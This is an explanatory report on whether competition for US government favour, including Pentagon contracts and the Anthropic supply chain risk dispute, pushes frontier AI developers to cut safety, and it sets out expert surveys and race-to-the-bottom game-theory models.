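# How competition for government favour affects AI developers' safety choices

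## What is the claim, and what can a government give an AI developer or take from it?

A few companies, known as frontier developers, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. These companies compete for customers, staff and computing power, and also for government favour. Government favour means benefits or protection that officials can grant or withhold at their discretion, such as contracts, access, permits and lenient rules. They compete for it mostly in Washington, where the federal government is a large customer, a regulator and the owner of networks that companies need permission to enter.

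Many worry that competition for government favour will lead AI developers to spend less on safety, or give up safeguards, to stay on good terms with officials. This worry has grown since early 2026, when the US Department of Defense cut off Anthropic over limits the company set on military use of its models. It is plausible, but it combines several claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

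### A chain of four links

Set out in order, the claim runs:

1. Developers want government favour.
2. That favour is scarce, or officials can withdraw it.
3. Officials reward speed or compliance more than caution.
4. Developers therefore cut safety below the level they would otherwise choose.

All four have to hold. If officials preferred well-tested models, competing for contracts would give companies a reason to test more, which would improve safety. And if developers cut corners on safety only because their commercial rivals do, government favour is not the cause.

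### What Washington can give or take

How much favour is worth depends on what officials control. In the United States the main levers are these:

- Contracts. Agencies pick their suppliers and can drop them. In July 2025 four American AI companies signed contracts with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million each, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*; seven months later President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the technology of one of the four, Anthropic.
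- Access to classified networks. Secret military work runs on closed systems, which a model can enter only with official approval. In May 2026 the Pentagon let in seven companies, which Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, lists as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services.
- Permits and power for data centres. The buildings that house AI chips need land, water and a grid connection, and officials can hurry or delay all of them. An executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to speed up permits for large data centres.
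- Export controls. The Commerce Department can restrict the sale abroad of advanced chips, and of models themselves. In June 2026 it restricted two Anthropic models for eighteen days, and the company switched both off for every customer in order to comply, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).
- Rules that override state law. Congress can replace state AI laws with one federal standard, and the Justice Department can attack them in court. A December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to set up a task force for such lawsuits.
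- Investigations. Agencies choose whom to investigate and how hard to press. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing names investigations and selective enforcement among the possible costs of its public positions on AI, according to a Greek account, Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*.
- Antitrust treatment. Competition authorities decide which agreements between rivals to treat as collusion. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The heads of rival companies voiced support, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts, and a joint slowdown is the sort of agreement that antitrust law may forbid.

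These levers differ in whom they reach. Contracts and subpoenas go to individual companies, while relief from state law applies to every developer at once. That gives developers a reason to lobby together and much less reason to compete with one another. Strictly speaking, competition for favour concerns what officials can give to one company and deny to its rival.

Courts set wide limits on that discretion. The Pentagon used two statutes to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that bars a supplier's products from defence contracts and from contractors' work on them. A judge in California struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other. The appeals judges asked only whether the defence secretary's finding was reasonable and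 resolved ambiguities in the statute in the government's favour, according to an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

### Three kinds of safety choice

The word "safety" in the last link covers three sorts of decision, and public argument often runs them together.

Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time a developer spends on finding and reducing the dangers of its models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records, for example, that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A usage restriction is a limit on what a customer may do with a model, set by contract or built into the model. One example is Anthropic's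 refusal to let the military use its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons. Support for regulation means asking public authorities to set requirements for the whole industry. The September 2026 statements on pacing count as such support insofar as they call for a limit that binds everyone.

A change in one of these does not prove a change in another. A developer that accepts the standard of "all lawful uses", under which the US military may use a model for anything the law allows, gives up a usage restriction. But it may spend as much on testing as before, or more, since soldiers have their own reasons to want a model that behaves predictably. A company could also turn down military work on principle and still release a consumer product before its testers have finished.

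Support for regulation is an even weaker guide to a developer's safety choices. A developer may oppose a bill that it thinks is badly drafted while spending heavily on safety, or back a law because the law would burden smaller rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest of pacing only if the whole industry does. That position is defensible, but it means that a developer's support for a common rule is little evidence of how it will behave until the rule exists.

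The three overlap in places. Building a restriction into a model takes engineering work, and a customer who wants it removed is asking for a different model as well as a different contract.

### What would count as evidence

Lobbying, offering discounts or accepting terms they had refused before would be evidence that developers want government favour, because each means giving something up to get it. A contract alone shows little, because selling to a large customer is ordinary business. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) used records that The Intercept had to sue for, and described an intimate relationship between the military and four developers. That closeness fits the claim, but a wish for revenue would explain it equally well. If a developer gives up a contract because it dislikes the terms, that is evidence against the claim, at least when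 favour requires accepting such terms.

The record on scarcity is mixed. Government favour is not very scarce when seven companies win it on the same day, and by the end of August 2026 the Pentagon's general AI portal offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The withdrawal of favour is much better documented. Eleven days later, the department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that once one partner proved unwilling to work as the department wished, officials made sure they had several providers (Newsmax, 2026, *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems*). Having several suppliers means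 that more companies win something, but also that each is easier to drop.

Developers' own warnings about losing government favour are weaker evidence than they look. Anthropic told investors that government attitudes could damage its relations with commercial customers. But Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) points out that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn that policy may change.

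Contract terms and selection decisions are better evidence of what officials reward than speeches are. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth likened Anthropic's position to "Boeing giving us airplanes and telling us who we can shoot at", according to Financial Express' *US military reaches deals with OpenAI, Google and other 5 tech companies*. But one of the May 2026 agreements called for human oversight of missions in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, according to an unnamed source in Newsmax. Officials who sign such a clause do not object to every limit. It also matters whether officials reward compliance or speed, because a demand for compliance threatens usage restrictions, while a demand for speed threatens testing, and so safety investment.

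The last link is the hardest to establish, because it requires comparing what a developer did with what it would otherwise have done. Strong evidence would be internal records showing that a company skipped a test or cut a safety team to meet an official's deadline, or a fall in safety spending only among developers that sought government work. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers less direct support. Participants adjusted to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. The support is indirect because the result concerns rivalry in general, not competition for government favour in particular.

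Seventeen former national security officials wrote in an October 2026 court filing that no company can keep a promise of safe development if "any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", as quoted in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. This is a prediction from people who wanted the court to reconsider its ruling. The safeguards at issue were usage restrictions.

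A developer that loses favour and keeps its safeguards would count against the link, as would a cut in safety that had purely commercial causes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that competition does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. Anyone who claims an effect has to show it in the particular setting.

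### Four borrowed terms

Discussions of the subject lean on four terms from economics and political science, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

In a race to the bottom, rivals each lower a standard to keep up, and all end up with a lower standard than they would have chosen together. If two developers each cut a month of testing to be first, neither gains a lead and both release less-tested models. In an arms race, each side builds up mainly because the other does, which need not lower any standard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI arms race would also be a race to the bottom, because building a very advanced system without regard for safety is faster and easier than building a safe one. The paper adds that regulation can sometimes halt a race to the bottom within a country, but that this is much harder between countries.

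Rent-seeking means spending effort to obtain a benefit from government instead of producing something of value. A developer that spends heavily on lobbying for a contract is rent-seeking, even if its models are as safe as ever. Regulatory capture means steering regulation towards the interests of the industry it should govern. Captured rules can be too weak, but they can also be strict in ways that suit the largest firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites warnings of this kind about government action on pacing, which critics fear could mainly protect established companies and their rents (the profits they could not earn under full competition).

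Of these terms, only "race to the bottom" includes a falling standard in its definition. The claim about government favour is that rent-seeking by AI developers turns into a race to the bottom on safety.

### How experts rate the pull of competition

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, lists competition among the market failures that make AI risks hard to manage. Many of the harms AI can do fall on third parties, so companies have less reason to prevent them than society would like. Bengio and colleagues write that competition also discourages caution, because firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may face a disadvantage against firms that put speed first. A company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They add that countries may likewise hesitate to adopt safety measures that slow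 them down if others seem not to be adopting any.

The wording is cautious, and some of the report's evidence points the other way. In 2025 twelve companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks, documents that describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Companies may not follow their published plans, and Bengio and colleagues find little evidence on how well the common safety measures work over the long run. Still, the frameworks are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that standards are falling everywhere. The report's discussion of competition presents governments as rivals of one another, and barely as customers whose favour a company might seek.

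*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in late 2025. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in several rounds, see one another's anonymous answers and can revise their own. The experts rated 24 risks from AI over the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic). "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

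With pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations, the estimate dropped to about 7%, while the estimate for dangerous capabilities dropped from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may have thought that a race is easier to mitigate than a dangerous capability, but the study's design cannot separate that explanation from others. One participant suggested that developers could form a mutual insurance company and use it to police each other and set minimum standards, with small nudges from government.

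Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and experts rated severity only in their own fields, where they may be unusually worried. They were specialists in AI risk and had no record as forecasters. Just nine reported working at a frontier AI company. The definition they worked from is a bigger problem here. It describes developers or states racing for advantage and "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", so an expert who accepted it had already granted that racing lowers safety and was estimating how bad the results would be. The definition also covers both companies and states, so the 16.6% figure doesn't separate out the danger that comes from firms courting a government.

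Saeri and colleagues' panel held two groups most responsible for dealing with AI risks: the developers of general-purpose models, and the governments, regulators and standards bodies that oversee them. Saeri and colleagues argue in their discussion that when competition penalises caution, developers are tempted to press those authorities for weaker rules, and both groups may weaken together.

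## Why do AI developers want to be close to government?

Developers have four plausible reasons to want government favour: revenue, protection from hostile action, influence that they could use to make AI safer, and a belief that their country should lead in the technology. A company's reason affects what it will give up. A company that wants revenue will drop a safeguard if a contract is worth more to it than the safeguard. One that wants influence to make AI safer should refuse at some point, since dropping too many safeguards defeats the purpose. Anthropic has publicly explained its reasons at length, but a company's account of its own motives is weak evidence unless the company has also made a sacrifice that fits the account.

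### Revenue and protection

Government work brings Anthropic little money. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) put the company's annualised revenue at $7 billion. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about 1.4% of that revenue per year. Government contracts brought in less than 1% of annual revenue by the time of the company's prospectus, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*, though the Pentagon had cut the company off by then. Anthropic had also offered Claude to the whole federal government for $1, which it can't have done for the immediate income.

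Government revenue may matter more to other developers. SpaceX, which owns xAI, told investors that strong relations with US agencies are critical to its business, NDTV Profit reports. But SpaceX also launches rockets for the government, so this is better evidence about the parent company than about its AI models.

Protection from government action looks like a stronger motive, because Washington can take away far more than it pays. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that the February 2026 ban and the supply chain risk designation may cause it "material revenue losses or business disruptions" (quoted in Business Standard). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warned that the dispute could harm its reputation however the court cases end. Commercial customers might delay purchases or ask for extra protection in their contracts.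 Nolan also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks in the filing.

People's actions in the first week of March 2026 are better evidence than the risk factors. The Information reported that some of Anthropic's investors contacted the Trump administration to calm the dispute, and that Amodei told a technology conference the company would try its "very best" to resolve it. Then a memo leaked in which Amodei had told staff he thought officials disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, had not offered "dictator-style praise" and had supported regulation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as safety theater*. Fortune (2026) reported that he soon apologised for the memo's tone and said that it was written within hours of a chaotic series of announcements and did not reflect his considered views.

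OpenAI's leaders have donated to funds linked to Trump, which Anthropic's leaders had not done. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a political fund that supports Trump, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, according to Futurism. Gifts this large suggest that the donors value good relations with the administration, but it is unclear from the gifts alone whether they wanted contracts, protection or lighter rules, or simply agreed with the president's politics. Altman has defended working with the government of the day on principle, calling it "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

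### Safety and national leadership

Anthropic's leaders say they want influence to get better rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei lists state laws that the company supported in California, New York and Illinois, all of which make developers disclose more about safety. He then calls for much stronger rules, under which outside evaluators would have to test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. Government could block the release of a model that failed. Because this power would be dangerous in partisan hands, he wants it to include safeguards against political favouritism.

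Amodei also gives national leadership as a reason. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), published in February 2026 during the Pentagon dispute, he said he believed in "the existential importance of using AI to defend the United States and other democracies". He also said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If the figure is right, that is more than the whole Pentagon agreement was worth. The refusal is real support for this motive but does not prove it, because it also kept Claude away from potential competitors and was likely to please officials in Washington.

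Wanting their country to lead in AI can make developers more or less careful about safety, depending on what they think leading means. A critique in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that talk of an "AI race" wrongly implies a finish line. It proposes defining American leadership as AI that is more useful, capable, reliable and safe. A developer who accepted that definition would see testing as part of leading, whereas one who believed in a finish line would see it as lost time.

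### The "seat at the table" argument

People who worry about AI risk and still build frontier models, or work for companies that do, often defend the choice by saying that it gives careful people a seat at the table. They tend to make the argument informally. Laid out in full, it has three steps:

1. A careful developer has to be at the frontier to get a hearing. Officials listen to the companies with the strongest models, because those companies know most about what is coming and because any rule will depend on their cooperation.
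2. With a hearing, the developer can improve laws and industry norms in ways that outside experts and campaigners could not.
3. That gain is larger than the harm the developer does by adding one more fast competitor to the race.

Anthropic early on made an argument similar to the first step of this reasoning, but about research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that the most serious dangers may appear only in the most capable models, so someone who puts safety first must work with those models. It adds that if they turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of it. Anthropic now writes on its policy pages that it has a "front-row seat" to the technology.

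Alberto (2026), a sceptic, gives the best example of the middle step in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and at first gave it only to selected partners, including the government. The Trump administration, which had opposed AI rules, then moved towards a voluntary review of new models before release. Alberto calls the model the true catalyst and thinks the new arrangement looks like a general version of what Anthropic already did. A think tank issuing the same warning could not have shown officials the model. Alberto also mentions other causes, including growing public concern in both parties and the departure of David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, who opposed regulation.

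The argument finally depends on whether a company's influence does more good than its part in the race does harm. Anthropic admitted in 2023 that it faced a "difficult trade-off": work meant to improve safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology, but too much caution would leave careful researchers studying models far behind the frontier. Defenders usually add that a careful company speeds up the race only slightly, since rivals would race anyway and would hire its staff and rent its chips if it closed. If so, the company needs less influence to justify taking part, but it may also have little influence on the rules.

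### The "race to the top"

Anthropic also thinks one company can improve the others without access to officials. One of its stated values, in *Making AI systems you can rely on*, is to "ignite a race to the top on safety", in which developers have to compete to build the safest and most secure systems. The idea is that one firm adopts a good practice and shows that it can still compete. Customers, job applicants and regulators then start to expect the practice, and rivals copy it to avoid looking worse.

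There is some evidence for this. Anthropic published an early safety policy, and by the end of 2025 a dozen companies had published or updated such policies. Competition also pushes companies to fix faults that customers can see. *Don't rely on a race to the top* gives the example of untrustworthy chatbot behaviour. Users complain, the company hurries out a fix, and its rival comes under pressure to find one too.

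The same essay explains that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer acts safely, and for a catastrophic risk the least careful developer may matter most. Meta published its safety framework 17 months after Anthropic's. The essay proposes adding "lifting up the floor", meaning regulation that every developer must meet, and grants that Anthropic never seems to have claimed that competition alone would be enough. Customers also cannot reward safety work they cannot see. A buyer notices when a model invents facts, but cannot easily tell that the developer skipped a test of whether the model would help with biological weapons.

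California's SB 53, one of the laws Anthropic supported, made a voluntary practice mandatory for the largest AI developers. It requires them to publish their safety protocols, which Anthropic already did and which had spread slowly as developers followed each other's example. The law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and Amodei writes that Anthropic proposed an early version of this exemption.

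### Why the price recurs and the benefit is hard to see

Critics of the "seat at the table" argument point out that a developer has to keep building leading models to keep its seat. Officials consult Anthropic because its models are among the best this year, and next year it will need new ones. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, and reads its prospectus as saying that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. A company with those obligations needs fast-growing revenue whether or not its influence in Washington does any good. The gain in step three therefore has to outweigh the added racing with every new generation of models, and the developer becomes less and less free to stop if it doesn't.

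Anthropic's early history partly fits the worry. It trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, but held off releasing it and used it for safety research. It began to deploy Claude once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. Alberto describes something similar with Mythos, which Anthropic planned to release more widely after OpenAI was selling better models to the public. Anthropic deserves some credit for this restraint, because waiting until others have caught up adds less to a race than going first. But its rivals' progress strongly influenced how long the restraint lasted.

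The benefit of influence is much harder to observe than a downside such as the release of a new model, because measuring the benefit requires knowing what the law would have said without that influence. California's SB 53 might have passed in much the same form if Anthropic had said nothing about it, or it might have failed.

Access can also fail to change policy. For years critics complained that Anthropic had never used its position to push for a coordinated slowdown. Amodei called for one in September 2026 and had dinner that autumn with Trump, who has largely rejected calls for more regulation, according to NDTV Profit. One refusal doesn't rule out influence, which can work slowly and on smaller questions, but a dinner with the president is poor evidence of it.

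Motives are also hard to judge because good and bad ones lead to the same conduct. A company that sincerely fears AI would warn officials about it, stay at the frontier and ask for strict testing, but so would a company that wanted to impress investors and burden smaller rivals. Alberto says he does not doubt Anthropic's honesty, yet he observes that its safety posture has always suited its competitive interests. Investors see a model's danger as a sign of how powerful it is, and officials see it as a reason to regulate.

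### Structural power-seeking

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, made a broader version of this point in 2024. He argued that the AI safety community, meaning the researchers, advocates and funders most worried about catastrophic risk, is "structurally power-seeking". By this he meant that its members tend to do things that greatly increase their power, whatever their intentions. They raise large sums, seek influence in governments and companies, place like-minded people in jobs, and try to keep some research and models from public release. He thought they tend to increase their power more than most advocacy movements do, because they judge actions by their consequences, feel great urgency and focus on elites.

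Ngo did not call them selfish, and he granted that nobody achieves much without some power. But he warned that outsiders can't verify motives, so they judge a proposal by who would gain power from it and resist it even when the arguments for it are good. He recommended that the community work more on legitimacy, for instance by informing the public and building safeguards against concentrated power.

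Several readers replied that Ngo's own employer was seeking far more power than the people he described. He added a disclosure and a note that the big AI companies are strongly power-seeking too. Other readers thought the comparison with other movements rested on impressions, since environmentalists have also courted elites, warned of deadlines and sought political control. A third group argued that asking a government to act differs from taking power, because someone who urges the US government to restrict AI gains hardly any power if it does.

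The last reply defends a campaigner better than it defends a company. If the government gained the power to block unsafe models, Anthropic would not hold that power, but it might pass the tests more easily than a new rival. In October 2025 Amodei already felt obliged to deny that Anthropic wanted to harm start-ups, and he pointed to the exemption in SB 53 and to the tens of thousands of start-ups among its customers. The denial may well be true, but Ngo's point is that many people will discount it anyway.

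Some critics object to the closeness itself. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, describes an old worry about "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies build powerful AI in close partnership with governments, and safety comes to depend on the rivalries of the people in charge. On this view, even a careful developer with influence in government adds to the danger, because too few share that influence. Amodei accepts part of the premise, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies.

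### The cost of courting one administration

A developer that wants influence has to get it from whoever holds office. After Trump's re-election, many organisations in AI policy, companies and think tanks alike, began to present their proposals as ways to beat China or secure American leadership. Some believed that very advanced AI would arrive within the presidential term, so this administration was the only one they could win over in time. The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* that many of these organisations made a mistake, because opportunism loses them credibility with both parties.

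Republican officials can recognise an organisation that has suddenly converted to their side. They might have seen it as a fairly neutral expert before, but now they see a political actor that is bad at politics. To be believed, the organisation must make real commitments, and these lose it support among Democrats, who will want to undo their opponents' policies when they return to power. Leicht thinks the most likely outcome is that the organisation fails to change Republican policy but looks so partisan in trying that Democrats reject it too.

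He adds that the quality of ideas suffers, because staff who keep asking what the current Congress will accept stop developing proposals that a later one might pass. Others can also use their slogans to support policies the staff dislike. Safety advocates had helped spread the language of winning the AI race, and the administration used it when it scrapped limits on chip exports that many of those advocates supported.

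Leicht exempts organisations whose views really match the administration's, and concedes that his argument is weaker for anyone who expects AI to transform the world within a few years. His argument also fits think tanks better than companies, because a think tank has little to offer except credibility, while a developer can sell a useful model even to officials who doubt the developer's sincerity.

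Anthropic acted in 2025 partly from conviction and partly to win the government's favour. In his October statement, Amodei listed the company's points of agreement with the Trump administration. Anthropic had praised the president's AI Action Plan, joined a White House pledge on health care and put former Trump officials on an advisory council. He also defended Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had struck out by 99 votes to 1. Four months later the administration cut Anthropic off. These gestures did not protect the company, though nobody can say whether officials thought them insincere or simply cared more about the terms of a contract.

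### Conduct that would separate the motives

When a developer accepts a loss of access to keep a safeguard, the choice is especially revealing about its motives, because neither government revenue nor a wish for protection explains it. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when Amodei wrote that the Pentagon's threats "do not change our position" on two usage restrictions. The contract was a small part of Anthropic's income, and refusing can attract customers and staff who admire the decision, so the motive may still have been commercial. But the threatened designation put much more than the contract at risk. The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic valued those two restrictions, but weak evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety investment.

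A developer that wants its country to lead in AI should act on that belief even when doing so helps a competitor. In the same statement, Amodei promised a smooth handover to another supplier if the Pentagon dropped Claude. That promise fits the belief, but a company that hoped to work with the Pentagon again would promise the same.

A developer that wants influence for the sake of safety should be willing to use it up by making requests officials do not want to hear, in private as well as in public, and by backing rules that cost the company more than its rivals. Support for mandatory testing is weak evidence of this willingness if the developer already runs the tests. Lobbying records and private correspondence would be more informative than essays, especially if they showed a company working against a rule it had praised.

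Similarly, if OpenAI's leaders gave about as much to the next administration, whatever its party, a desire for access would explain their donations better than political conviction would.

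## Why would a race make developers choose less safety than they want?

A developer can want its AI to be safe and still cut corners, because it expects that it would otherwise lose to rivals that do. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treated this as a collective action problem in which all the companies might prefer that everyone took more care, but each would be at a disadvantage if it were careful alone. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

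Whether the argument holds depends on how much a company gains by cutting corners, what it loses if someone else wins, and who suffers if the AI turns out to be dangerous. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models to state these conditions precisely, and two researchers have had people play a small race for money. In this work, the prize goes to whoever builds the first or strongest system, and no government picks the winner.

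### Capability, safety and enmity

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a model that many later papers on AI races refer back to. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, under these rules:

- Each team has a capability, c. Chance sets it anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
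- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first and wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

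The maximum capability, µ, measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If µ is 0.5, even the weakest team can overtake the strongest by doing this, but if µ is 10, it seldom changes the order. A company that would go bankrupt if it came second would have a high enmity, e, even if it felt no hatred for the winner.

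Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others' cuts, until no team would gain from cutting further.

### A worked case with two teams

Suppose two teams have the maximum enmity of 1 and µ is 1.5. The danger of their race depends on what they know about their own and each other's capabilities.

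Suppose first that neither team knows anything, even about itself. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the situation in AI research in 2013, because an organisation could know its staff and resources well without knowing how hard the problem was. Both teams start at full safety, and one considers lowering s by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by 0.01/µ, or about 0.67 percentage points. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team, which is 1 at this point, so the higher chance of winning is worth about 0.0067. The cut also adds a one-percentage-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut.

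Its rival reasons the same way. As both keep cutting, winning becomes worth less to them because it more often ends in disaster. At s = 0.75, where the chance of disaster is 25%, the gain from a further cut equals the loss. The general formula for this point is s = µ/(e × n), where n is the number of teams, and s stays at 1 whenever the formula gives 1 or more.

Racing leaves both teams worse off. If both stayed at full safety, each would win half the time, for an expected payoff of 0.5, but in equilibrium each can expect only 0.375. Both would agree to stay at full safety, but each would then be tempted to break the agreement, which is how a race can make developers choose less safety than they want.

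If each team instead knows its own capability but not its rival's, its equilibrium safety level is its capability divided by (e × n − e + 1), again capped at 1. For two teams at maximum enmity, that is half the team's capability. A team with a capability of 1.4 chooses a safety level of 0.7, while a team with 0.4 chooses 0.2, because a weak team has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. The stronger team still wins every time. Averaged over all the capabilities the two teams might have, the chance of disaster is 50%.

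Finally, suppose that everyone knows everything and that the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 0.9. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.7, and the follower could beat it with any safety level below 0.2. At maximum enmity the follower would do so, because it considers a victory for the leader no better than a disaster. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the gap between the two capabilities, so that the follower could not overtake it even with no precautions at all. (With lower enmity the leader can choose a higher safety level, equal to the gap divided by e.) The average chance of disaster over all possible pairs of capabilities is about 52%.

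### Rivals, enmity and information

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for other races in which µ is 1.5:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Enmity always raises the danger in this model, because it makes beating a rival worth more and does nothing to make a disaster worse.

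Adding teams usually raises the chance of disaster too, but the reason depends on what the teams know. If they know nothing, a team has more reason to cut safety in a field of five than in a field of two. The cut improves its chance of winning by the same amount, but the team would win only one time in five, so its own carelessness will rarely cause the disaster. If they know everything, a larger field tends to put the second-best team closer behind the best, which leaves the leader less room for caution. The exception is when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams take risks then, and the winner of a large field is unlikely to be weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

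The effect of information surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A weak team that knows its own capability knows it has to gamble, and a leader that knows everyone's capability can see how close the next team is. Which kind of knowledge is worse depends on the circumstances. When skill matters a great deal, knowing every team's capability is more dangerous, because one close rival is enough to make the winner reckless. If teams know only their own capability, the winner is reckless only when every team is weak, which seldom happens.

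This result is fragile. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager find in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* that a race is less risky when everyone knows everyone's capabilities than when each side knows only its own, unless a small lead is enough to decide the outcome. When capabilities are known, rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less hard, while those who discover that they are close reduce safety drastically.

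Frontier developers know a good deal about each other, since anyone can compare the models they release. But they keep newer systems in-house for a time, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this gap in its model. The theory cannot settle whether developers would be safer knowing less. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy might reduce the danger in some races, but it also makes it harder for teams to trust one another and reach agreements. The researchers have more confidence in merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research towards methods in which skipping precautions gains little.

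The model is also limited by its simplicity: it has a single winner, and each team chooses its safety level only once. But companies release a new AI model every few months and can change course after each one. Newer work, such as Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) and a model by Fudenberg and Koh, looks instead at how fast developers choose to advance.

### A fixed budget for speed and safety

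In the 2013 model, a team picks a safety level directly. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each firm divide limited resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises the firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Shifting resources to safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. This is closer to the choice a frontier developer faces, because chips running safety tests cannot train the next model at the same time.

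Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues first consider splitting the same total resources among more firms. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its budget to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and the risk of catastrophe if it arrives goes up.

They also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of competing firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the industry is so careless that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, yet the firms keep racing.

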